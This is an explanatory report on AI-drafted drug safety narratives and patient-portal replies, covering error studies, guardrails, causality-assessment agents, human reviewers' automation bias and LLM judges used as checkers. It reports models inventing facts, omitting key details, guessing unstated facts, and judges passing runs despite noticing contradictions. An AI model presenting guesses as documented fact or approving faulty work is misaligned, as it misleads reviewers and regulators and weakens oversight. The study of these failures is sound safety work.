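A senior emergency doctor then rated the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57, but some errors scored much higher. In one summary, GPT-4 filled in a blacked-out passage by stating that the patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. The doctor rated that error 6, for potential severe permanent harm. Two omissions scored 4. One summary failed to mention that staff had triggered the hospital's stroke alert, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

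### Filling in forms and writing letters

The GPT-4 pilot that CIOMS describes is one of the few tests to use documents from clinical studies. The model's answers were correct 85% to 100% of the time for these documents, compared with 60% to 100% for reports from patient support programmes, which companies run to help people take their medicines. Trial sites mostly fill in standard forms, which may explain the difference.

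Corrections averaged two or three per case, or about 3.5% of the items. Although that error rate is low per item, it is high per case, because if the errors fell at random, only about one case in eleven would contain none. The errors may well have clustered in a few difficult cases, leaving more of the others clean, but the averages don't show whether they did. The averages also include only the mistakes that the four reviewers noticed.

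Bayer has tested AI in daily work to draft letters asking patients or doctors for more details about a reported reaction. Benaïche's *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* compared two nine-week periods in 2024 at the company's French drug safety department, one before and one after three staff began using a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The model filled in one of two approved templates and translated the questions into French, and a staff member reviewed each letter before it went out. Cases took 23% less time with the tool.

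The recipients answered about as often as before (20 of 48 in one period and 27 of 74 in the other). With so few letters, the comparison could easily have missed a drop of ten percentage points. The reply rate is also an indirect measure of a letter's quality, because a recipient can reply to a letter that asks the wrong question. Still, the task is a sensible place to start, because the template limits what the model can get wrong and a badly worded question usually leads to a second letter rather than a false entry in a safety database.

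### Guardrails around a draft

Researchers at the drug company GSK, Harvard and MIT carried out the most detailed study of automatic checks on AI-drafted case reports, with funding from GSK. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) trained a model to turn Japanese case reports into English narratives and built three guardrails around it. *Scientific Reports* published the study in July 2025 as *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*.

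The team further trained mT5-XL, an open model from Google, on about 131,000 reports in four languages from GSK's safety database, paired with English versions from a contractor. The input combined coded fields, such as dates and seriousness, with the reporter's own prose, so the task involved drafting as well as translation.

Safety specialists, mostly from GSK, judged the English text for 210 Japanese cases. Two of them reviewed each case independently, and a senior expert settled disagreements. They found that:

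- 73 of the 210 drafts (35%) were clinically accurate
- 71% had a wrong or missing adverse event, or a wrong outcome
- 64% had wrong dates or times
- 60% had a wrong drug name or wrong details about a drug
- 41% contained contradictions.

The drafts averaged about 3.4 on a five-point scale for correctness, even though two in three were clinically inaccurate. Results had been much better in a pilot, where reviewers accepted 16 of 20 drafts and found no wrong dates.

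The human translations were also imperfect. Bilingual specialists checked the contractor's English versions of the same 210 cases and found that 125 adequately captured the meaning of the Japanese. A sponsor will judge the model too harshly if it compares an AI draft with an ideal narrative instead of the narratives it currently sends.

#### Screening the incoming document

One guardrail checks the incoming document before the model writes anything. The software converts the document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measures how far that embedding is from those of known case reports. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the software discards the document or passes it to a person.

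The team tested the check on 80 genuine reports and 25 other texts, including 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. Its AUROC was 0.80, which means that it rates a randomly chosen unsuitable text as more unusual than a randomly chosen genuine report about 80% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5. The check is useful for sorting incoming documents, but a sponsor would be rash to let the software discard any that nobody has read, because unusual reports are sometimes important.

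#### Matching names against term lists

Another guardrail runs after the model has written its draft. The software searches the source and the draft for every drug name in GSK's own dictionary and every adverse event in MedDRA, the standard dictionary of medical terms for regulators and drug companies. It treats a brand name and its generic equivalent as the same drug, and lists any term that appears in only one of the two texts. Any case with such a term leaves the normal process and goes to a further automatic step or to a person for correction.

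Hakim and colleagues call an invented drug name a "never event", the hospital term for a mistake that proper precautions should always prevent. In a random sample of 20 of the 210 drafts, the check flagged every drug name that the model had made up. That sample is too small to show that the check never fails, but exact comparison with a list should be fairly dependable when the names are on the list and correctly spelt. Hakim and colleagues also see a benefit in removing such errors before human review, because a reviewer who corrects a false drug name might later remember it as true.

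The check works in both directions, so it can find some omissions. If the family doctor's note mentions paracetamol and the draft does not, the software should flag the difference, but only if someone gave the model the note.

The check is known to miss some misspelt names. If a draft spells a drug correctly in one sentence and wrongly in another, the correct spelling satisfies the check and the wrong one goes through. The check would also send many sound drafts to a person because of adverse events, many of which remained unmatched even in the contractor's translations. This may be because the names of events contain so many ordinary words.

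A more basic limit is that the check matches the names of drugs and events without testing what the draft says about them. It would not distinguish "she had no jaundice" from "she had jaundice", or detect that a draft had swapped the suspected drug with another the patient happened to be taking. It also does not cover doses, dates or whether the patient improved after stopping the treatment. Hakim and colleagues list misreporting the effects of stopping or restarting a drug as another never event that their system does not yet prevent.

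#### Scoring the model's uncertainty

The last guardrail uses the probabilities that the model calculates as it writes. At each step, the software takes the probability *p* of every fragment that could come next and computes the entropy of the whole set:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

Entropy is low when one fragment is almost certain and high when the probability is spread over many. With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely fragments give an entropy of 1, while a split of 99% to 1% gives about 0.08. The software highlights the draft's most uncertain words in three shades, for the top 10%, 5% and 1%, so that a reviewer can check them first. Because it ranks words within a draft, even a flawless draft gets some highlighting.

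When the team averaged the entropy over each draft, the clinically accurate drafts tended to have higher uncertainty than the inaccurate ones, so higher uncertainty was not a sign of error. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been more confident in the cases it was likely to get wrong. FDA's team had also examined the probabilities behind its models' summaries and found no useful pattern, even in an answer that Gemma had made up entirely after an incomplete prompt.

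The highlighting is meant to find weak spots within a draft, so an average over the whole draft is not quite the right test. The study gives one worked example of this use but no count. Highlighting may still help, but until someone measures its effect, reviewers have no good reason to read the plain text less carefully than the highlighted text, and they might do worse with the colours than without them.

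### Judging cause

Safety reports contain judgements as well as facts, and several groups have tested how well models judge what caused a reaction. *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate, Poncato and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026), says that the models' clinical reasoning was inconsistent and that they had difficulty recognising reactions already listed in the product information. The follow-up had no specific grant and shares one author with the earlier study.

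MARCA divides the job among four AI agents, each a model with its own instructions. One searches the medical literature for the drug and the event. Another checks whether the drug's label lists the event, and a third classifies the event as something a doctor can observe or something only the patient can feel. The fourth writes an assessment of the case. The agents run on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2.

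The assessment follows the Naranjo scale, a set of ten questions about a suspected reaction. They include whether the event came after the drug, whether it improved when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether something else could explain it. The total score rates the drug's role as doubtful (0 or less), possible (1 to 4), probable (5 to 8) or definite (9 or more).

Lopez and colleagues applied this to 215 FAERS reports, which contained 1,562 drug-event pairs. The final category matched the experts' category in 79.4% of pairs. Earlier tests of single models on the same scale had reached 63% and 72%, but on different cases.

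Raw agreement flatters a system when most answers are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

MARCA's kappa for the final category was 0.587, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time. Chance agreement was much higher on some individual questions. On five of the ten, MARCA and the experts agreed on every pairing because the answer was always zero. People who file FAERS reports rarely say, for example, whether anyone measured the drug in the patient's blood.

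The weakest result was on the question of whether something other than the drug could have caused the event, such as paracetamol in the liver case. Agreement was 85.4%, but kappa was only 0.269. MARCA attributed events to other causes more readily than the experts did. Of the 685 pairings the experts rated as possible, MARCA rated 195 as doubtful. In a trial, a change from possible to doubtful could mean the sponsor sends no expedited report.

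The study design may also have overstated how well MARCA's agents performed. A junior assessor read the agents' output and scored each question. The experts' reference scores also began with a junior assessor, whose work a senior expert then reviewed. If the same person did both jobs, some of the agreement is between that person's own scores. A single report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairings. The software also cut each case to 1,400 characters, or roughly 200 words, before passing it to the models, which removed the later parts of long cases. Lopez and colleagues conclude that MARCA should support expert judgement and not replace it, which seems right on this evidence.

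### Noticing what is missing

A model can also draw unsupported conclusions from missing information. *Confident but unsupported*, an audit of models that assess liver injury from drugs, warns that an answer may treat a lack of evidence as reassuring, or cite real records but overstate what they prove. If the hospital's letter in the arthritis trial did not mention a test for viral hepatitis, a draft saying the doctors found no viral hepatitis would be literally true but misleading, because they might not have tested for it.

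*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle such gaps. Minnesota requires hospitals to report 29 kinds of adverse event, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. Han and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI data company Scale AI, used a language model to write 5,074 short accounts of hospital incidents. Fifteen models had to decide whether each incident was reportable, not reportable or uncertain. In 1,362 accounts a decisive fact was missing, but the model being tested could get it by asking a second model. In another 257, the facts were complete but the rules did not settle whether the incident was reportable, so "uncertain" was the correct answer.

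Two patient safety experts checked 90 of the accounts and agreed with the intended answer in 87. The table lists five of the models. MedGemma is a Google model with additional medical training.

| Model | Correct, all facts given | Correct, a fact missing | Correct, rules unclear | Asked nothing when a fact was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6% | 92.4% | 65.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 91.9% | 66.5% | 16.0% |
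| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.8% | 89.9% | 56.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 88.7% | 7.8% | 26.2% |
| MedGemma (27B) | 60.3% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |

GPT-5's overall accuracy was 90.2%, but it recognised fewer than one in twelve of the unclear cases. Those cases made up only 5% of the test, so they barely affected overall accuracy. When GPT-5 got them wrong, it mostly called the incident reportable. For safety reports, that is usually the less dangerous error, but real warnings are harder to find when a sponsor reports everything.

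The last column matters most for drafting. GPT-5 asked no questions in 26.2% of the cases with a missing fact but gave a wrong answer in 11.3%, so in at least 14.9% of these cases it reached the right answer without knowing the fact that decided it. A lucky guess counts as a success in the test, but in a narrative it would be an invented fact that happened to be true. A reviewer would have to check the records to tell it from a documented fact.

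The three models with extra medical training almost never requested more information, so a sponsor should not assume that a medical model is safer. The results for the best general models are encouraging, but they come from artificial cases and a helpful source that answered at once. A drafting tool often has no one to supply missing information, so its developer has to give it a way to mark gaps, such as a field for "not stated in the records", and then test whether the model uses it.

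### Draft errors by consequence

Most of these studies sort errors by form, such as a wrong date, a wrong drug or an omission. Sorting them by what each error could change is more useful for deciding how closely a person needs to read a draft. Here are the main kinds, with examples from the case of the woman who developed liver damage in the arthritis trial.

| Error | Example | What it could change |
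|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The draft says she recovered after stopping the drug, but no record covers this | Adds false evidence against the drug |
| Omission | The draft leaves out the paracetamol | Hides another possible cause |
| Wrong date or order | The draft puts her jaundice before her first dose | Appears to clear the drug |
| Lost negation | "Tests negative for viral hepatitis" becomes "tests for viral hepatitis positive" | Supplies a false alternative cause |
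| Changed seriousness | "Admitted to hospital" becomes "seen in the emergency department" | May stop an expedited report |
| Changed causality | The investigator's "possibly related" becomes "unlikely to be related" | May stop an expedited report and misstates a doctor's opinion |

These kinds of error overlap. A wrong date is often harmless, but it matters when it leads someone to the wrong conclusion about what caused the event. Dating a blood test one day late probably won't change the case, but getting the date of the first dose wrong by a month may lead the sponsor to drop it.

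Average scores are worst at revealing lost negations and changes to seriousness or causality. Such an error can be a single word, so it barely changes a similarity score, and the draft can still contain all the right terms when checked against term lists. These errors are probably also rarer than wrong dates or misspelt drug names, so the few drafts that contain them have little effect on the average.

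Omissions are missed for a different reason. An accuracy score covers only what the draft contains, so a draft that leaves out the difficult parts can score higher. A separate completeness score helps, but it will usually count the paracetamol as one missing item among dozens. Wrong dates are easier to detect because they are common and can be scored separately, as Cytel did, though the combined score of 7.5 then hid the 6.4 for dates. Invented facts are easier to detect than omissions but harder than wrong dates. Software can catch a drug that is not in the source, but an invented recovery is harder to catch because it uses ordinary words and fits the story.

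A sponsor that tests a drafting tool would therefore learn more from the share of drafts that contain each kind of error than from an average score. It would also need to test many cases. If a tool changes the seriousness of one case in a hundred, the sponsor would have to test about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

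## How well human reviewers catch errors in AI drafts

Testing a drafting tool measures how often its drafts are wrong, but how many of those drafts reach a regulator or a participant also depends on the person who reviews them first. Most evidence about these reviewers comes from doctors and nurses who answer questions through a patient portal, the messaging service attached to a hospital's records. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI in clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

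### Planted errors in replies to patients

The most direct test is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a serious fault:

- one misspelt the name of a medicine
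- one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- one treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians, on average, passed 66.6% of faulty drafts without correcting the fault. At least 13 physicians missed each of the four faults, 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis, and only one physician corrected all four.

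Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each fault, so at least 20% must have edited the draft without correcting the fault. A sponsor that logs its reviewers' edits therefore can't assume that a reviewer who edited a draft also checked it for errors.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, though nearly all of that 75% had just sent at least one faulty reply.

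The study was small, with 20 physicians and four faults. If 13 of 20 people miss a fault, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 82%. The patients were also fictitious, which could have made the physicians less careful than usual, though people who know researchers are watching may be more careful.

A bigger limitation is that every physician worked from a draft, so the study does not show how many would have made the same mistakes alone. A physician who had not seen the latest vaccination guidance might have given the same outdated advice without a draft. Some may have noticed the misspelt medicine but left it uncorrected because they thought the patient would understand it. The blood clot and the ketoacidosis are more worrying, because a doctor who missed either could leave a patient at home who needed hospital care.

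In an older study from 2024, Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, did compare replies written with and without AI drafts. Six radiation oncologists answered questions from 100 invented cancer patients, then edited GPT-4's answers to the same questions. The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies the doctors had written on their own.

The doctors may simply have liked the drafts, which contained more educational material than their own replies. But a draft can also change what a doctor thinks to mention. A safety physician who would have written that the arthritis drug probably caused the liver damage might accept a draft in which a causal role "cannot be excluded", because that wording isn't strictly wrong.

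The oncologists judged that 7.1% of the drafts could put the patient at risk if nobody edited them and 0.6% could put the patient at risk of death, most often because GPT-4 had not told the patient to get medical care urgently. These figures include only the dangers the doctors noticed, so they don't measure how many the doctors missed.

### AI drafts in daily clinic use

Staff in real clinics don't use most AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, several of them from live record systems. Clinicians used 12% of the drafts in one pilot, 20% in another and 17.5% in a third. In a follow-up to the third pilot that added nurses, use rose to 35.8%, but staff sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

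The savings in time were small or absent. In a pilot with 162 staff, clinicians spent as long as before reading and writing messages, although they reported less exhaustion. In another, physicians with access to drafts took longer to read messages, wrote longer replies and saved no time on replying. A study at NYU was more favourable. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* put the saving at about 20 seconds a reply, but noted that reviewing and editing the drafts might take up the time saved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, describes low adoption and a near-universal need for editing.

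Low uptake is somewhat reassuring, since a draft that a doctor ignores can't directly harm the patient. However, these pilots included no deliberately planted errors, so the amount of editing doesn't show how many errors remained. Clinicians can also easily reject a draft when they would only have to type three sentences themselves. A safety physician with a four-page narrative due in two days has more reason to keep the draft.

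A larger body of work compares AI drafts with clinicians' replies offline, without anyone sending the drafts. The largest recent example is a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient portal conversations. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hospital network did not allow the team's models to handle live messages. About 144,000 of the conversations served as training data, and the team scored drafts on 700 cases. Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, can give the impression of live use because it describes a portal "that uses AI to draft responses".

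A language model scored each draft by comparing it with a clinician's reply to the same message and estimating how much the clinician would have to add and delete. The best drafting models would have reduced editing by 25% to 26%. When the team used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, the reduction was 24%.

Much of the editing in live pilots may therefore reflect differences in taste or judgement between clinicians. A reviewer who rewrites half of every draft may be thorough or may just prefer her own phrasing, so sponsors should be wary of judging how well their staff check drafts by how much they edit.

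In the Dartmouth data, the AI drafts also rarely asked questions, an omission that is easy to miss. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special adaptation did so in 2%. For questions about medicines, the figures were 30% and 5%. The models gave a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, against 34% for clinicians. The gap in questions is very large, although some of the clinicians wrote their replies for the study, following a guide to the elements of a good reply, and may have asked more questions than they would on a busy day.

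In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require a change in diet, but a physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who checked each sentence could have approved the draft because its answer was reasonable. To notice the missing question about pregnancy, the reviewer would have had to think about the patient first. Similarly, if a participant in the arthritis trial wrote that she felt tired, a draft could sensibly recommend rest but omit any question about whether her eyes had turned yellow.

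Drafts from newer models may need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing where the replies came from. Drafts from Epic, a widely used hospital record system, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected to spend less effort editing them. The study did not measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe. If most drafts soon need no changes, the low uptake in the early pilots will be a poor guide to how people treat newer drafts.

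### Automation bias

Biro and colleagues suggest automation bias as one reason for the missed errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential explanation of this bias by Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed the bias, and the complacency that often goes with it, to how people allocate attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one that a machine seems to be handling.

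A safety physician who writes a narrative from scratch has to open the hospital's letter to learn what happened. If she reviews an AI draft instead, she can read it through and approve it without opening the letter.

The bias can be very strong in experiments. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

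Errors are probably harder to catch in a narrative than in a mammogram suggestion. The radiologist checks a single category with all the evidence on the screen, while a narrative contains dozens of statements, and the evidence for them may be spread over several documents. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also notes that giving reasons for an AI's decision does not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice.

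Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answers with sources and let them revise their own. The system was useful overall, raising the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

However, in 48 cases the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. When the physician thought that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one citation seemed to support it, the physician did so in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the questions with persuasive citations may have been harder. But the result is a reason for caution about drafting tools that link each sentence to a source document. For example, a draft might say that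 the doctors found no viral hepatitis and link to a genuine page of blood results with no hepatitis test on it. A hurried reviewer could easily take the page as confirmation.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, specialists abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% is lower than the miss rate in Biro's study, but the two aren't comparable, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right and there was no error to catch.

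The best evidence for human review comes from speech recognition, where software types up what a doctor dictates. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking tools, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both percentages were calculated the same way, about one in eight errors remained after review, compared with two in three in Biro's simulation.

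Two differences probably explain much of the gap. First, speech recognition errors often turn a sentence into nonsense, while a language model's errors usually read well. Second, a doctor who dictated a note can check it against her memory of what she said, but a safety physician at the sponsor was not there when the husband phoned.

### When errors are rare

Biro and colleagues also suggest that reviewers may have experienced a "vigilance decrement" because most of the drafts were sound, and complacency increases with a system's reliability. A related pattern occurs in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. They stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

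In Biro's simulation, 4 of 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. If only 2% of a sponsor's drafts were faulty, its reviewers would read 49 sound drafts for every faulty one, and they might miss more than two thirds of the faults. It is hard to estimate how many more, because Biro and colleagues did not vary the error rate, and checking a narrative against medical records is not much like searching an X-ray. The mammography experiment is an even weaker guide to low error rates, because 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong.

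### How many errors get through

A simple formula combines the quality of the drafts with the quality of the review:

errors sent = drafts × draft error rate × miss rate

Suppose a tool writes 1,000 drafts, 2% of them contain a serious error, and the reviewers miss 70% of those:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.70 = 14

The reviewers correct six of the 20 faulty drafts and send the other 14. At five minutes per draft, reading all the drafts takes about 83 hours, or 14 hours for each error caught. That may still be worthwhile if one of the six errors obscured a case of liver failure. If the reviewers missed one error in eight, as in the speech recognition figures, they would send two or three faulty drafts.

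An error rate of 2% is also low compared with published tests. In the emergency department study by Williams and colleagues, 10% of GPT-4's summaries contradicted the doctor's note. At a 10% error rate, a trial with 30 SUSARs a year would send about two faulty reports a year, even if a person reviewed every draft.

A better tool may make its reviewers less careful, so the two rates in the formula are not independent. This could cancel a modest improvement or even leave the sponsor worse off. If nobody read the drafts, the miss rate would be 100%, so a tool with an error rate of 1.4% would send out 14 errors, as many as before, and one with a rate of 1.7% would send out 17. Only a tool with an error rate below 1.4% is certain to improve on the original arrangement, however careless its reviewers become. This assumes that the remaining errors are no more harmful than the old ones. A better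 model might mostly stop misspelling drug names but still leave out paracetamol, in which case the number of errors would fall by more than the harm they could cause.

An obvious remedy is a second reviewer. If two people each miss 70% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 49%:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 9.8

In practice, the two readers will probably tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that half of the 20 faulty drafts contain easy errors, which each reader misses 40% of the time, and the other half contain hard ones, which nobody notices. Each reader still misses 70% overall. On average, both readers will miss 1.6 of the ten easy errors and all ten hard ones, for a total of 11.6. A third reader would reduce this only to about 10.6.

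Hard errors of this sort are common when both reviewers have the same incomplete information. Without the family doctor's note, neither will find out about the paracetamol, however carefully they read. The second reviewer may also read less carefully after seeing that a colleague has approved the draft.

### A second model as the checker

Another proposal is to have a second AI model, called an LLM judge, read each draft and flag likely errors. It doesn't get tired after 49 sound drafts, and it can read far more drafts than a person can.

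Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested language models as judges using fault injection, which means putting known errors into correct work. The work was done by AI agents in a simulated hospital record system, on tasks such as looking up a potassium level and ordering a supplement. Ghafouri copied the correct runs and introduced one error into each copy, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test. Six openly available models then judged 416 faulty runs and their correct counterparts.

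The main measure was the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of correct runs flagged, because a judge that flags everything will catch every error. The measure is 0 for a judge that cannot tell faulty runs from correct ones and 1 for a perfect judge.

Judges that saw only the task and the agent's final answer scored about 0 and flagged 56% of the correct runs. When they also saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the actual records, their average score rose to 0.75. A checker for safety reports would therefore need the source documents, as a human reviewer does.

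Misreported values, such as a laboratory result that differs from the record, were the hardest errors to detect, even with the full records. The average judge flagged 49% of them. They are also the errors most similar to a mistake in a narrative. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge acknowledged the contradiction but passed the run anyway. Judges that saw the agent's reasoning caught fewer misreported values than judges that saw only its actions and the records.

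Combining all six judges raised the score only to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge, because they largely missed the same errors. Choosing a medical model did not prevent missed errors either. MedGemma, the only judge with extra medical training, passed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

A different type of checker helped more. Ghafouri wrote a program with fixed rules, such as confirming the patient's identity and checking that the agent had looked up a required test. The program alone found 71% of the errors and a majority of the judges found 87%, but together they found 97%. The program caught every skipped test but none of the wrong codes for tests, drugs or referrals, which most judges caught.

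The 97% is probably too optimistic for real use. Ghafouri counted a run as correct only if it had already passed the program's rules, so the program could not raise a false alarm on a correct run. Each faulty run contained exactly one error, and many of the errors were of types the rules covered. Similar rules could check the dates and doses in a narrative, but a rule that detects a softened opinion about cause would be much harder to write.

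#### Errors that leave nothing to point at

LLM judges have particular trouble with omissions. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of medical consultation notes. Fox works at Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems. One note in each pair was clean and the other had a single error, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and something added or altered in the rest. Each judge also had the transcript of the consultation.

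The team measured how often a judge scored the faulty note lower than the same note without the error, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge setups, the results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

In practice, a checker has no error-free version of the note for comparison. When the judges assessed one note at a time, the best of the designs that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, hardly better than chance. Those judges all used one family of models, with no extra computation for reasoning. A judge from Google's Gemini family did better, flagging about 20% of the omissions with few false alarms, but it was still much worse at catching omissions than other errors.

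Fox and colleagues think that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to check. They got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The most sensitive version still found only 36.9% of the omissions, and it falsely flagged 6.2% of clean notes. Neither version could reliably detect that a fact was missing from its proper place if the note mentioned it elsewhere.

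People may miss different errors than models do. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This is weak evidence because the simulation included only four faults, and *For the record* cites simulations in which omissions seemed particularly hard for clinicians to spot. But if people and models do tend to miss different errors, a person and a model would make a better pair of reviewers than two people or two models.

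#### What the warnings are worth

When errors are rare, even a good checker's warnings are often false. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real. At 5%, the share would be 63%.

Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges, flagged 85% of faulty runs and 3% of correct ones. If it performed equally well on the 1,000 drafts in the earlier example, it would flag 17 of the 20 faulty drafts and about 29 sound ones. If all 20 errors were omissions, the best omission checker that Fox and colleagues tested would flag about seven of them, along with 61 sound drafts.

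If people read only the 46 drafts that the first checker flags, three faulty drafts would go out unread. If the reviewers still missed 70% of the errors in the drafts they read, another 12 would go out, for a total of 15. That is about as many as when people read all 1,000 drafts, with a small fraction of the work. If the warnings helped reviewers enough to cut the share they missed to 20%, the total would fall to six or seven.

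Flags could well help reviewers, since more than a third of the flagged drafts would be faulty, giving reviewers a reason to look closely. A warning that identifies the missing fact should help more than a general warning that something may be wrong. But reviewers who dismiss 29 false warnings may also start to dismiss the real ones. Neither Ghafouri nor Fox and colleagues measured what people did with the flags.

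### From clinic inboxes to trial staff

Like the physicians in Biro's study, an investigator who replies to a participant reads a short message, often between other tasks, and has to notice when a symptom is more urgent than the draft suggests. It seems reasonable to expect investigators to make similar mistakes. They also have to know the trial's own rules, such as the liver test result at which a participant must stop the drug, and may find errors about those rules harder to notice than errors about ordinary medicine.

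The comparison with a sponsor's safety staff is looser. Safety staff have days instead of minutes for most reports, a standard structure to follow, and experience in comparing narratives with source documents, which should lower their miss rate. But they have never met the participant, and the records are longer and may contradict each other. They also can't ignore a poor draft as clinicians ignored most of theirs, because the sponsor has to file a report.

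The drug safety studies in the previous section provide only indirect evidence. The figures from the GPT-4 pilot include only the errors that its reviewers noticed. In the study by Hakim and colleagues, two specialists checked each draft and found inaccuracies in about two thirds of them. Safety staff can evidently find many errors when that is their whole task, but one person working alone through a queue of drafts that are nearly always right might not do as well.

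Neither study inserted known errors into the drafts to measure how many the reviewers missed, as Biro and colleagues did with physicians. A sponsor that uses 70% in the formula for its own safety staff is therefore relying on a figure from 20 physicians doing a different job. The true figure for its staff could be much lower, but the sponsor would have to insert known errors into its own drafts to find out.

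## Automated messages about suicidal thoughts

A case report can usually wait a few hours for a reviewer. A message to a participant who has just reported thoughts of suicide is harder to delay, because she may have filled in the questionnaire alone late at night, when nobody is working at the trial site. In a common arrangement, software immediately sends her a fixed message with the number of a crisis line and alerts a clinician, who phones her.

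Trials outside psychiatry need these alerts too. Brenner, Sullan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Suicide risk and REDCap* that US veterans with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, have a raised risk of suicide. Researchers have often excluded people at risk when they doubted that they could monitor them safely, so a patient who reports suicidal thoughts soon after an ALS diagnosis could lose the chance to join a trial of a drug that might extend their life. A dependable alert system would make it easier to enroll such patients.

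### How a trial finds out

Trials usually ask about suicidal thoughts directly, with a standard questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, a nine-question measure of depression. Its last question, item 9, asks how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The answers run from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The question is broad, so an old man who feels ready to die of his cancer and a student planning an overdose may give the same answer.

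The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale separates such cases better. The six items in its short screening version cover, in order, the wish to be dead, general thoughts of killing oneself, a method (item 3), an intention to act (item 4), a worked-out plan (item 5) and behaviour such as preparations or an attempt (item 6). Some trials instead use the Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation, which has 19 items in its Chinese version.

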